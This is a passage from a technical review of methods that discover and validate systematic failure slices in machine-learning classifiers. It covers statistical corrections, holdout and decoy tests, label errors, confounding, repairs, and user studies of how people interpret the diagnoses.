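| Outdoors | 10.2% | 6.0% | 0.15 |

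By the usual rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues use in several experiments, Slice Finder would reject "rainy" and "dark" separately, then report "rainy and dark". With a minimum of 0.35, it would report "rainy" and never reach the better rule, because it doesn't add conditions to a slice that already qualifies. This keeps the rules short and reduces the number of tests, but it can hide the combination that matters.

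Testing more rules raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 4,087,975 tests and a normal error rate of 20%, a slice of 30 images would need at least 21 errors to pass, and few real weaknesses are that severe.

Slice Finder instead uses α-investing, which treats the permitted risk of false alarms as a budget. Each test uses some of this budget, and each significant result adds to it. The method is designed to keep the expected number of false findings below a set fraction of the expected number of all findings, and it doesn't require the number of tests to be known in advance. Slice Finder tests short rules and large slices first and uses the whole budget on each test. This works well if the early slices are real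 weaknesses, but one early result that isn't significant can leave no budget for testing later slices.

The published evidence for this safeguard is limited. Chung and colleagues compare α-investing with other corrections on census data, but they contradict themselves about which correction produced more false findings. In their other experiments, they assume that every slice is significant. One of the top slices from the decision-tree version of Slice Finder had a large effect size, 1.07, but contained only five people, which is too few to be reliable evidence of an error pattern.

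*AutoSlicer* (2022) also tests candidate slices against a p-value threshold, and uses a minimum slice size to shorten the search.

### Testing the rules on data left out of the search

A simpler safeguard is to search for rules in one set of images and test them on another. The second set doesn't contain the images that produced a false rule, so the rule's error rate there should be about normal. In the example with a 20% error rate, a false rule would show at least 12 errors among 30 new images only about 1% of the time. About 86% of PRIME's rules for Living17 still showed an accuracy drop of at least 25 points on new images, far more than would be expected by chance.

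If new images are not available, the developer has to split the existing ones, which makes each slice smaller. Suppose a developer divides every slice of 30 into two halves of 15 and requires at least eight errors in each half:

| Requirement | False rules among 10,000 slices | Chance of finding a slice with a true error rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 errors in 30 images | 2.3 | 18% |
| At least 8 errors in each half | 0.2 | 5% |

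The split removes most of the false rules but also most of the moderate weaknesses. A lower requirement for the second half would be a better compromise, because by then the developer is testing a few rules instead of thousands.

The second set is a fair test only if the developer fixes the rules and thresholds before looking at it. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) follows this principle in a study of bird photographs. After pilot experiments, he fixed the method for choosing a vulnerable group. He then applied it to five newly trained networks and settled the choice for each network before the final evaluation. The method chose the same group all five times, so the choice did not depend on one lucky training run.

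### How JANUS measures luck with decoys

Repantis and colleagues combine a holdout test with a direct estimate of what chance can produce. In their audit method, JANUS, the auditor must settle on a list of yes-or-no properties of the test examples before looking at the errors. JANUS splits the examples into a discovery half and a holdout half. In the discovery half, it calculates how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property.

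JANUS then creates decoys, which are fake properties unrelated to the errors. To make one, it picks a real property at random and shuffles its yes and no answers among the discovery examples, leaving the model's errors where they are. If 40 of 80 questions have the real property, 40 also have the decoy, but those 40 are chosen at random. Any difference in error rate between questions with and without a decoy is therefore due to chance.

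A real property passes the discovery stage if its difference is large compared with those of the decoys. For each possible threshold, JANUS estimates the share of the selected properties that are false:

estimated false share = (number of properties ÷ number of decoys) × decoys above the threshold ÷ properties above the threshold

Suppose an auditor tests 10 properties with 200 decoys, and 6 of the properties and 12 of the decoys exceed a threshold. The estimate is (10 ÷ 200) × 12 ÷ 6 = 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%, so this threshold would be acceptable. It then checks the selected properties on the holdout half. To confirm a property, JANUS requires a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction, with enough examples on both sides.

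### What survived the audit

Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the 160 questions about linked tables, where they had deliberately made some questions harder. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Difference in discovery half | Difference in holdout half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 points | +48 points |
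| Three lookups, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 points | +42 points |
| Three lookups, indirect question, distracting rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 points | +34 points |
| Three lookups, distracting rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 points | +42 points |
| Three lookups, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 points | +30 points |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 points | −30 points |

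The four properties that failed were indirect questions, distracting rows, the combination of these two, and tables written as running text. All five properties linked to more errors include the three lookups, so the audit found only one weakness. Some of the added conditions go with fewer errors. The error rate is 65.0% for questions with three lookups, but 57.5% for those that also have tables written as running text. JANUS tests whether a combination is associated with errors but doesn't check whether each part of it matters, so it would benefit from a redundancy check like PRIME's.

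On the two public benchmarks, none of the seven properties for MuSiQue or the 41 for LongBench v2 passed the discovery stage, so JANUS confirmed none of them, although SliceLine had found groups with high error rates in both. A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how easily such groups could mislead an auditor. In the discovery half, 20 of 34 properties had error-rate differences of at least 10 points, but only one had a larger difference than 95% of the decoys. Texts that mentioned many named entities had an error rate 36 points lower than other texts in the discovery half, but only 5 points lower in the holdout half. "Few named entities" was also one of the conditions in SliceLine's worst slice for LongBench v2.

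These results don't prove that SliceLine's slices were false. JANUS tested individual properties for these benchmarks, while SliceLine looked for combinations. The samples were also small, with 150 questions from MuSiQue and 115 from LongBench v2. In simulations with samples of this size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It needed a difference of about 37 points in the MuSiQue setup and 47 in the LongBench setup to find a real pattern 80% of the time. An auditor with about a hundred examples can therefore confirm only very severe weaknesses.

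### Are decoys better than ordinary tests?

Repantis and colleagues also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. With 10 properties and a 10% limit on the expected share of false findings, the limits are 0.01 for the smallest p-value, 0.02 for the next, and so on. The procedure accepts every property up to and including the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

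With the same holdout check, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties as JANUS and also found nothing on the public benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real patterns, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of the simulated LongBench audits, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. In a similar simulation, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore the better choice for a fixed list of yes-or-no properties.

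Shuffling is more useful for testing an entire search. A developer can shuffle the "right" and "wrong" marks among the images and run the search again. Any rules it returns are due to chance. Each image keeps its tags, so the shuffled search has the same overlapping slices as the real one. Repantis and colleagues include a test of this kind, which compares each property's difference with the largest difference in every shuffled audit. PRIME's search of Living17 took under five minutes, so 100 shuffled searches would take about eight hours. If the real search found 132 rules and the shuffled ones averaged three, the developer could expect most of the 132 to reflect real patterns.

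### Collecting every example that fits a description

Developers often suspect a weakness after seeing a few mistakes, but statistical tests require a complete slice. For instance, they may notice that a toxic-comment classifier has flagged several harmless comments about Muslims. To test this suspicion, they need all the comments about Muslims, including those the classifier got right. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey.

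In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use language models to collect these examples. Their program, SemSlicer, turns a description into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims. In the most accurate automatic version, GPT-4 Turbo answers the question for eight varied examples. Flan-T5, a smaller and cheaper model, then labels the whole dataset, using the eight answered examples as a guide. A person can also improve the question before labelling begins.

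The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices from four collections of text that already had reference labels. The automatic version had an average F1 of 71.6%, which rose to 75.9% with human help. But the results ranged from 97.0% for book reviews to 29.8% for comments about men. Keyword searches can do much worse. Searching for the word "location" found only 5.9% of the hotel reviews about location, while a longer list of phrases, written after reading many of the reviews, found 65%.

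SemSlicer is also cheap. The researchers estimated that labelling 6,000 comments for one description cost $1.69 with the automatic version, $9.56 with human help, and $432 with crowd workers. The automatic version took about 15 minutes. These were 2024 models, so newer ones would probably be more accurate.

Even imperfect slices were usually good enough to reveal a weakness. Accuracy was significantly lower on seven of the 26 reference slices than on the whole datasets they came from, and the same was true of SemSlicer's versions of all seven. SemSlicer also produced one false alarm, in a set of test cases for hate speech. The classifier was right about 70.6% of the comments about gay people, slightly above its overall accuracy of 69.4%, but only 63.8% of the comments in SemSlicer's version of that slice. Missing or wrongly included comments can therefore create an apparent weakness as well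 as hide a real one.

The test shows that SemSlicer's labels usually lead to the same conclusion as the reference labels. It doesn't show that all seven weaknesses would appear again in new data, because both sets of labels covered the same comments. When testing a description, a developer should also leave out the mistakes that suggested it, or they will count as evidence for it.

Changing the description of the texts to search for gives a researcher another chance to find a pattern by luck. In a case study, a researcher first used SemSlicer to find texts about gender, then realised that their real interest was imbalances of power. With the new slices, the researcher found that a language model's judgements of texts about age and power agreed much less with those of people over 40. This pattern may be real, but the researcher found it after revising the description and comparing several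 age groups, so it needs to be tested on new texts.

SemSlicer's approach would work well alongside methods such as Spotlight and PlaneSpot. The groups these methods find can mislead even when they look coherent, as in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example.

### How benchmarks reward the wrong results

Researchers usually compare discovery methods on datasets with known weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues object that such tests measure only whether a method can find errors that people have already annotated. A method could find the known errors on blond men and waterbirds on land but miss every weakness that nobody has labeled.

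An evaluation can also penalize a method for finding a real weakness that wasn't planted. Chung and colleagues planted weak slices in census data and counted any other slice that Slice Finder returned as wrong. They acknowledge that some of these may have been real weaknesses of the income classifier. Measuring each slice's error rate instead avoids this problem, but a high error rate doesn't show that a weakness is systematic, since any random collection of misclassified images has an error rate of 100%.

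Precision@10 avoids penalising new discoveries by considering only the best match for each known slice. The disadvantage is that false slices cost nothing, and returning more of them can raise the score. Suppose that a known slice contains 10% of a large set of images, and a useless method returns groups of ten images chosen at random. Its average Precision@10 would be:

| Random groups returned | Average Precision@10 |
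|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

With 1,000 random groups, the best one contains about five members of the known slice on average, although the groups as a whole give a developer no information.

Real methods differ greatly in how many slices they return. In the GESD comparison, HiBug2 had about 36 times as many attempts at matching the known slices as GH-ESD. GH-ESD still won, so the number of attempts can't explain its lead, but the extra attempts may have raised HiBug2's score.

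A fairer comparison would have every method return the same number of slices. Researchers could then report how many known weaknesses each method found, and test the remaining slices on new data to see how many were real weaknesses. SpotCheck's false discovery rate already measures the share of slices that are useless, which is possible only because its designers know every planted weakness. On real photographs, a slice that matches no known weakness may be the most valuable result, because it may be a new one.

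### When the label is wrong

A rule can pass all these tests and still not describe a weakness of the model, because some apparent errors are due to wrong labels. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes their classifier for deciding whether messages to and from a chatbot are harmful. The researchers read a sample of the classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks and attribute a "substantial share" of them to labels that are ambiguous or arguably wrong.

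Some examples convincingly suggest that the benchmark is at fault rather than GLiGuard. One benchmark labels the message "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, so it counts GLiGuard's flag as an error. Another message, labelled unsafe, asks how to "wipe out the competition". The benchmarks also include fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators labelled unsafe because of what came before. GLiGuard receives only the fragment, so it cannot use that context.

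Zaratiana and colleagues don't say how many errors they read or how many had doubtful labels. They also had an interest in blaming the labels, and they looked only at cases where GLiGuard disagreed with the label. Correcting just those labels can only raise GLiGuard's score. Some labels are probably also wrong where GLiGuard agrees with them, and correcting those would lower its score.

The errors they accept as genuine also have a pattern. GLiGuard sometimes flags harmless messages that contain words such as "punish", and it misses harmful requests hidden in long fictional stories. A search for failure rules could find "contains a threatening word", which would describe a fault in the classifier, just as easily as "short fragment of a conversation", which would mostly describe a fault in the benchmark. If a developer responded to the second rule by adding more training fragments labelled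 the same way, the classifier would learn to flag innocent remarks.

Wrong labels can easily produce a rule, as Chung and colleagues showed with artificial data. They started with a classifier that made no mistakes, then made some slices look weak by reversing half of the labels in them. Slice Finder found many of these slices, even though the classifier was correct on them.

To separate the two kinds of error, a developer needs people to relabel a sample of the slice without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample should include answers marked correct as well as those marked wrong. Suppose 12 of the 32 missed signals in the rainy, dark photographs turn out not to be visible, and the other labels are right. The slice would then have 20 misses in 68 photographs, an error rate of 29% instead of 40%. The detector would still have a serious problem in rain and darkness, but more than a third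 of its apparent misses would have been labeling errors.

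## Whether the named concepts cause the errors

Even when the labels are correct, a failure rule that holds up on new photographs can name the wrong cause. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gets 45% of blurred photographs wrong and 5% of sharp ones, whatever the weather. Snow appears in 200 of the 1,000 test photographs. Most of the snowy photographs come from a region where the cars have older cameras, so 120 of the 200 are blurred, compared with 80 of the other 800.

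| Photographs | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, blurred | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Snow, sharp | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| No snow, blurred | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| No snow, sharp | 720 | 36 | 5% |
| All with snow | 200 | 58 | 29% |
| All without snow | 800 | 72 | 9% |

Snow has no effect on this classifier, but a developer who compares only the weather will find an error rate of 29% in snow and 9% elsewhere. The failure rule "snow" is true, and it would pass the tests meant to catch false rules. Chance would produce such a gap in fewer than one in a million test sets, and new photographs from the same cars would confirm it.

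Splitting the photographs by blur reveals the mistake, because within each group the error rate is the same with and without snow. Photographs with snow have a higher error rate overall only because 60% of them are blurred, compared with 10% of the others. A decision tree would split by blur first and gain nothing from then splitting by snow. A program that lists every slice with a high error rate could still return both "blurred" and "snow", so the developer would have to compare them in a table like this one.

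The split shows only that snow makes no difference once the blur is known. The table would look the same if snow on the lens had blurred the photographs. Snow would then be an indirect cause of the errors, and the remedy would be a heated lens instead of a newer camera.

### What a missing concept costs

If "blurred" is not in the vocabulary, nobody can split the photographs by whether they are blurred, and "snow" may be the best rule available. That rule covers 58 of the 130 errors but misses the 36 on blurred photographs without snow. Keeping the cars out of snow would reduce the error rate from 13% to 9%, whereas better cameras could reduce it to 5%.

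The wrong rule can also make a failed repair look successful. Suppose the company trains the classifier on more snowy photographs, then tests it on snowy photographs from its newest cars, whose photographs are all sharp. The error rate in snow would fall from 29% to 5% even if the training had changed nothing.

Having a tag for blur doesn't solve the problem if the tag is unreliable. Suppose a tagger is right about 85% of blurred photographs and 85% of sharp ones. Among photographs tagged "blurred", the classifier's error rate would be 41% with snow and 20% without. Among those tagged "sharp", it would be 13% with snow and 6% without. Snow would still appear to cause errors, because splitting the photographs by tag removes only part of the difference in blur between those with snow and those without.

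### Describing the data or the classifier

Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they use failure rules for different purposes. Singla and colleagues want to describe the data, whereas Konforti and colleagues want to explain the classifier's answers.

A description of the errors that doesn't identify their cause is often enough for deciding what data to collect. It has to identify photographs on which the classifier fails, and the new photographs have to share whatever causes those failures. Explaining how the classifier reaches its answers requires evidence that changing the named concept would change those answers.

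Ghosh and colleagues treat these two claims as equivalent. When LADDER finds that a classifier does much worse on images without an attribute, they call the classifier biased on that attribute. By the same reasoning, the traffic-sign classifier would be biased towards scenes without snow, which is false.

Their example of collapsed lungs without chest tubes is more plausible, because a tube is easy to see and often accompanies the diagnosis. But patients without tubes may also have smaller collapses, which are harder to detect. Either way, a hospital would have good reason to collect more X-rays of untreated patients. Erasing tubes from the training images, however, would help only if the classifier relies on them.

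### Do concept scores depend on the concept?

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether concept scores respond to the right part of an image. They used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public collections, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about them.

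The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and made 50 copies with different regions blacked out. If the "lesion" score depends on lesions, it should change more when more of the lesion area is covered. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. They also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, from 0 for none of it to 1 for all of it. The table shows the range across the four collections:

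| Concept | Source of score | Correlation when covered | Overlap after adding date | Overlap after adding logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | MedSAM | 0.41–0.62 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 |
| Lesions | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.18–0.45 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Blood vessels | MedSAM | 0.13–0.50 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 |
| Blood vessels | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.58–0.71 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | MedSAM | 0.31–0.49 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 |
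| Optic disc | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.17–0.38 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither model was better for every concept, so a developer has to check each concept separately. The tests also need to be read together. Qwen2.5-VL's explanations for lesions barely changed when a date appeared, but its lesion scores also changed little when the lesions were covered, so some of that stability may only mean that the score does not depend much on the image.

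These figures are rough because each collection supplied only ten photographs, and only seven of the 24 correlations behind the table were statistically significant. The paper also reports how well the important regions matched the real structures, but many of these figures for Qwen2.5-VL are identical to four decimal places to results from a different test. This is probably a copying error, so those figures are best ignored.

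Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not prove causation. The tests examine the link between a photograph and a concept score, and do not involve any classifier's errors. A score that passes is suitable for use in a failure rule, but the concept named in the rule may still not be what causes the errors.

### When a model supplies the name

Some classifiers learn their own concepts during training, and other models name those concepts afterwards. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) built text classifiers of this kind for emotions, news topics and toxic comments. For each learned concept, they collected the phrases and examples that activated it most strongly, along with contrasting phrases. Two language models proposed names, and a third chose between them.

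The researchers then audited 100 names from each classifier. In three separate passes, an automated auditor scored each name from 1 to 5 on whether the evidence supported it, whether the evidence was coherent, and whether the name was specific enough. The strict standard required at least 4, 4 and 3 on these scales. The relaxed standard required at least 4 for support and 3 for coherence. A name was accepted if it met the standard in at least two passes:

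| Classifier | Accepted, strict | Accepted, relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 65.0% | 69.0% |
| News topics | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Toxic comments | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 65.0% | 71.3% |

Some of the rejected names were too narrow, such as "Oil" for a concept that also responded to welfare protests and an airport collapse. Others were wrong. "Politics" named a concept whose evidence was mainly about sports teams and injuries, and "Negative Moral Character / thank" named one with several examples of people saying thank you.

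An error rate of about one in three is serious for failure rules because they often combine concepts. If the errors were independent, both names in a two-concept rule would meet the strict standard only 42% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the auditors were also language models and might accept or reject names for the same bad reasons. A human check would be more convincing.

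Ranjbar and colleagues separately tested whether the classifiers used these concepts. For each text, they set to zero the ten concepts that most supported the classifier's answer. In the emotion classifier, this reduced the probability of the selected emotion by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 points for ten random concepts. For toxic comments, the reductions were 35 and 0.3 points.

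The comparison with random concepts is too easy a test because the researchers chose the ten concepts that contributed most to the answer, so removing them was bound to have a large effect. In the toxicity classifier, the ten most active concepts also accounted for 96% of all concept activity, so most random choices would have removed almost none of it. An emotion classifier with a simpler design and no training to keep its concepts distinct showed an even larger reduction, of 49 points. A large effect shows that the classifier uses a particular number, but not that the number means what its name suggests.

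### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a failure rule is useful, adding training data for its slice should reduce the errors. Chen and colleagues tested HiBug2 this way on three models: one that recognised bears, one that located the joints in human bodies and one that detected cars and pedestrians. They tagged a separate pool of images, added those that matched the worst slices to the training data, and compared the results with adding the same number of random images. The table shows accuracy for the bears and average precision, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, for the other two:

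| Extra images chosen by | Bears | Human poses | Cars and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
| Random selection | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.655 |
| HiBug | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.673 |
| HiBug2 | 0.839 | 0.839 | 0.683 |

The random selection, which served as a control, produced 63% of HiBug2's improvement on bears, so most of that gain came from having more data. On cars and pedestrians it produced only 13%, which is good evidence that HiBug2 found especially useful images. However, the scores cover the whole test set, not just the slices HiBug2 named, so they don't show whether the errors in those slices disappeared.

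Even a clear advantage over random images wouldn't show that the named concepts cause the errors. In the snow example, 500 random photographs would include about 100 blurred ones, while 500 snowy photographs from the same cars would include about 300. So choosing snowy photographs would probably work better than choosing at random, even though snow is irrelevant. A fairer test would be to train one copy of the classifier on extra photographs that are snowy but sharp, and another on extra photographs that are blurred but not snowy.

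Comparing models can also help to find the cause of errors. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, compared with 31% among three image classifiers. They suggest that the detectors' errors come mostly from the difficulty of the task and the classifiers' errors more from their data. This is reasonable, but training on similar data could also cause the detectors to make the same errors.

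### Better results with weaker controls

Zhang and colleagues report a larger improvement from GH-ESD, which had identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness of object detectors. They continued training a detector on 3,252 images with bicycles. Ordinary training raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training meant to give more weight to the difficult cases raised it to 33.6.

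The two versions differed in more than their treatment of hidden bicycles. The second used a learning rate five times as high, so each training step changed the network more. It also grouped objects by class and by whether the image probably contained a hidden bicycle, then gave these groups equal weight at the start. The equal weighting could have improved results for bicycles in general by making them count more relative to people and other common objects.

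The method was supposed to increase the weight of groups with high losses during training, but with the published settings, a group whose loss was always 1 higher than another's would end with only about 2% more weight after about 2,030 steps. The researchers also measured performance on all bicycles, not just hidden ones. A better control would use the same learning rate and grouping but shuffle the "hidden bicycle" marks among the images.

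Zhang and colleagues also compared repairs on two classification datasets with known weaknesses. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever known group the classifier handles worst, and averaged it over ten runs:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% |

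How well a method finds the known slices is a poor guide to how well the repair based on its slices works. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS had the same Precision@10, but the repair based on Domino's slices worked far better. LADDER's Precision@10 was slightly lower, yet its slices led to a better repair than either of the others. On Waterbirds, the differences are too small to rank the methods.

LADDER's result is not directly comparable with the others because its repair trains a separate classifier for each slice and combines their predictions. For the other methods, the researchers retrained only the final layer, using the images most and least likely to belong to any failure slice. The comparison also leaves out the unrepaired classifiers and a repair based on random slices, so the table doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the diagnosis.

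### Shortcuts that replace one another

A repair can also fail because the classifier starts to rely more on another shortcut, a feature that often accompanies a class but does not define it, such as the pole under a traffic light. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcut learning in language models, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others.

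*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) has since analysed this mathematically for training on edited images, such as photographs with a new background or with a watermark removed. It proves that, in a simplified linear model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts, but that accuracy on other groups can fall.

An invented linear detector shows how both can be true. It adds 3 points for a lit lamp, adds 2 for a pole or subtracts 2 if there is none, and adds or subtracts 1 in the same way for a road junction. Training on edited images removes the effect of poles and raises the effect of junctions to 1.5. A higher total means that the detector recognises a real traffic light more reliably:

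| Traffic light shown with | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pole and junction | 6 | 4.5 |
| Junction only | 2 | 4.5 |
| Pole only | 4 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 |

The lowest total rises from 0 to 1.5, so the repair helps where the detector was weakest. But the total for signals with a pole and no junction falls from 4 to 1.5. A developer who checked only this group might conclude that the diagnosis was wrong, although the detector had relied on poles. After a repair, developers should therefore search for failure rules again and measure every group.

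Alavi reports that simulations match the theory and that neural networks trained on synthetic and real images show the predicted pattern. He also finds that the edits must leave the correct answer unchanged. If an edit accidentally removes the lamp while the label is still "traffic light", the detector learns to ignore lamps. In one version of his model, a single bad edit can make the classifier ignore the feature that defines the class.

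Ranjbar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they repaired their toxicity classifier. They froze the trained network and learned only how strongly each concept should count, partly to make the classifier's score change less when one identity term was swapped for another. The average change fell from 0.448 to 0.236. The classifier became better at ranking harmless comments that mention an identity below toxic comments that don't (from 0.905 to 0.934, where 1 is perfect), but worse at ranking toxic comments that mention an identity above harmless ones that don't (from 0.970 to 0.951). The repair did not use the concepts' names, so it provides no evidence that the names were right.

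### Changing one concept at a time

The most direct way to separate cause from correlation is to change only the concept and measure the errors again. In the snow example, a developer could take 200 sharp photographs without snow, on which the classifier makes about ten errors. Adding snow while keeping the photographs sharp should still produce about ten errors. Blurring the originals without adding snow should produce about 90.

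Every version contains the same photographs, so the developer can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Testing a rule about a combination requires four versions of each photograph. For "rainy and dark", these would be the original, one with rain, one with darkness and one with both. If errors increased greatly only in the version with both, the combination would be the cause.

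Editing a photograph can itself cause errors. For example, artificial snow might cover part of a sign or leave traces that confuse the classifier, so people should check the edited photographs without seeing the classifier's answers. Testing a harmless edit of similar size, such as adding fallen leaves beside the road, would show how many errors come from the editing itself.

Existing tests usually either change more than the named concept or leave the photograph unchanged. Rezaei and colleagues generated entirely new scenes from PRIME's rules, so the pictures differed in many ways besides the tags. Mollapour and colleagues blacked out regions, which also removes everything else in them. In a concept bottleneck model, such as those used with CB-SLICE, a developer can change exactly one concept score, but this tests how the model uses the score, not how it responds to snow in a photograph.

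When editing is unreliable, an engineer can photograph each sign twice from the same place, once in focus and once out of focus. If errors rise only in the out-of-focus photographs, blur is the cause. The engineer should then ask people to read the blurred signs. If they can't, the photographs have lost the necessary information, and the company needs better cameras instead of more training data.

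## Whether people reach correct conclusions from these diagnoses

Someone has to read the output of these methods and form a belief about the classifier, such as "it misses stop signs in snow", before an engineer can choose between better cameras and more training photographs. If that belief is wrong, the engineer may choose the wrong repair even when the method works well.

When researchers test their methods on people, some measure whether people can describe a slice, some measure whether they like the tool, and a few check whether their conclusions about the model are true. A confident description or a high rating doesn't show that a conclusion is right, though researchers often treat either as a sign that it is. For example, someone could look at 20 photographs of stop signs that the model missed, describe them as "snowy", and rate the tool five out of five. They would still be wrong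 to blame the snow if the model recognizes stop signs as well in other snowy photographs as in photographs without snow.

### What people could describe with Barlow

Singla and colleagues ran two studies with people in 2020. The larger one tested whether crowd workers could understand the visual features that Barlow uses in its rules. The researchers collected 5,971 answers from 312 workers about 1,200 features, ten from each of 120 groups of ImageNet photographs. Workers looked at Barlow's photographs, heatmaps and altered copies for a feature, described the feature in up to three words and again in up to 15, then rated how easy it was to describe and how confident they felt.

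More than 800 of the features had average ratings above 3 for both ease and confidence. When asked which view helped most, workers chose the heatmaps in 43% of answers, the altered photographs in 18%, both in 32% and neither in 7%. "Neither" was the majority answer for only 11 of the 1,200 features. Singla and colleagues take this as further evidence that the views explain the features, although a worker can find a heatmap helpful and still misread it.

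A better test is whether different workers gave the same description. Singla and colleagues measured this by comparing embeddings of the descriptions. They published five features that workers found easy to describe and five that workers found difficult, including these:

| Class | Workers' rating | Short descriptions | Similarity of longer descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.54 |
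| Scuba diver | Easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.38 |
| Garden spider | Easy | branching forms; shoes; body of creature; exotic arachnid; black color | 0.32 |
| Pole | Difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.47 |

The longer descriptions had an average similarity of 0.42 for both the five easy features and the five difficult ones. With only ten selected examples and a crude measure, this result isn't conclusive, but it gives little reason to think that people will describe a feature in the same way if they find it easy to describe.

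### What practitioners proposed to do

The smaller study tested the whole method with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft, all with computer vision experience. In one-hour sessions, Singla and colleagues asked them to imagine that their team was about to deploy a network and wanted to know where it failed and what to do about it. Each practitioner examined two groups of photographs. For each group, they saw the photographs, the views of each feature, and a small decision tree with the error rate and error coverage at every node.

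All 14 participants could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could do so for both. At least ten therefore succeeded with the second group, which is the fairer test because the researchers picked it at random. They had chosen the first from five groups whose features crowd workers found easy to describe. Participants who struggled with a group said that a feature seemed to combine several things, such as sky and wires, or that they couldn't tell how a photograph changed as the feature's value rose. They wanted to see more than five examples.

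One practitioner decided that a feature for seat belts was really detecting hair and should not be used. Another concluded that the network recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against clean backgrounds. When asked how they would reduce the errors, the practitioners most often proposed collecting more data, and some suggested changing the network's design. They were enthusiastic about the tool in a private survey at the end.

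Singla and colleagues did not check whether any of these conclusions were true, but their published figures allow a rough check of one proposal. A practitioner who examined tiger cats wanted to find out whether most of them had a green background in the training data and, if so, to add more varied photographs. The network misclassified 77% of all tiger cats and 88% of those in which the "green background" feature was weak. The photographs with the weak feature contained 95% of the errors, so they must have made up about 84% of all the tiger cat photographs. Most tiger cats in the training data therefore probably did not have a green background. The network failed on most of the many photographs without much greenery, so it is doubtful that adding more would have helped. This practitioner planned to check first, but the study does not show how many others would have acted on a false belief.

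### Testing people's hypotheses

In a 2023 study, Johnson and colleagues checked whether the conclusions people reached were correct. They believed their study was the first to do this for slice discovery methods, although they listed three earlier studies that checked the hypotheses people formed with other tools.

They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, without planting any faults. They then chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and examined the photographs in which the network failed to find them. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices per object, 40 in total. For comparison, they made 20 more slices from randomly chosen mistakes, to imitate a developer who simply looks through the errors.

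The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or computer vision, or had worked in the field. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. Each slice appeared as 20 photographs, with the network's mistakes outlined in red. For each slice, participants described one kind of photograph they thought the network did worse on, selected the photographs in the slice that fitted their description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three people saw each slice, and the participants produced 180 hypotheses in total.

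To test a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by how well they matched that phrase. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched "a photo of a giraffe". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the photographs it described.

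For 44 of the hypotheses, the researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs, so they left them out. Of the remaining 136, 70 were correct, or 51%:
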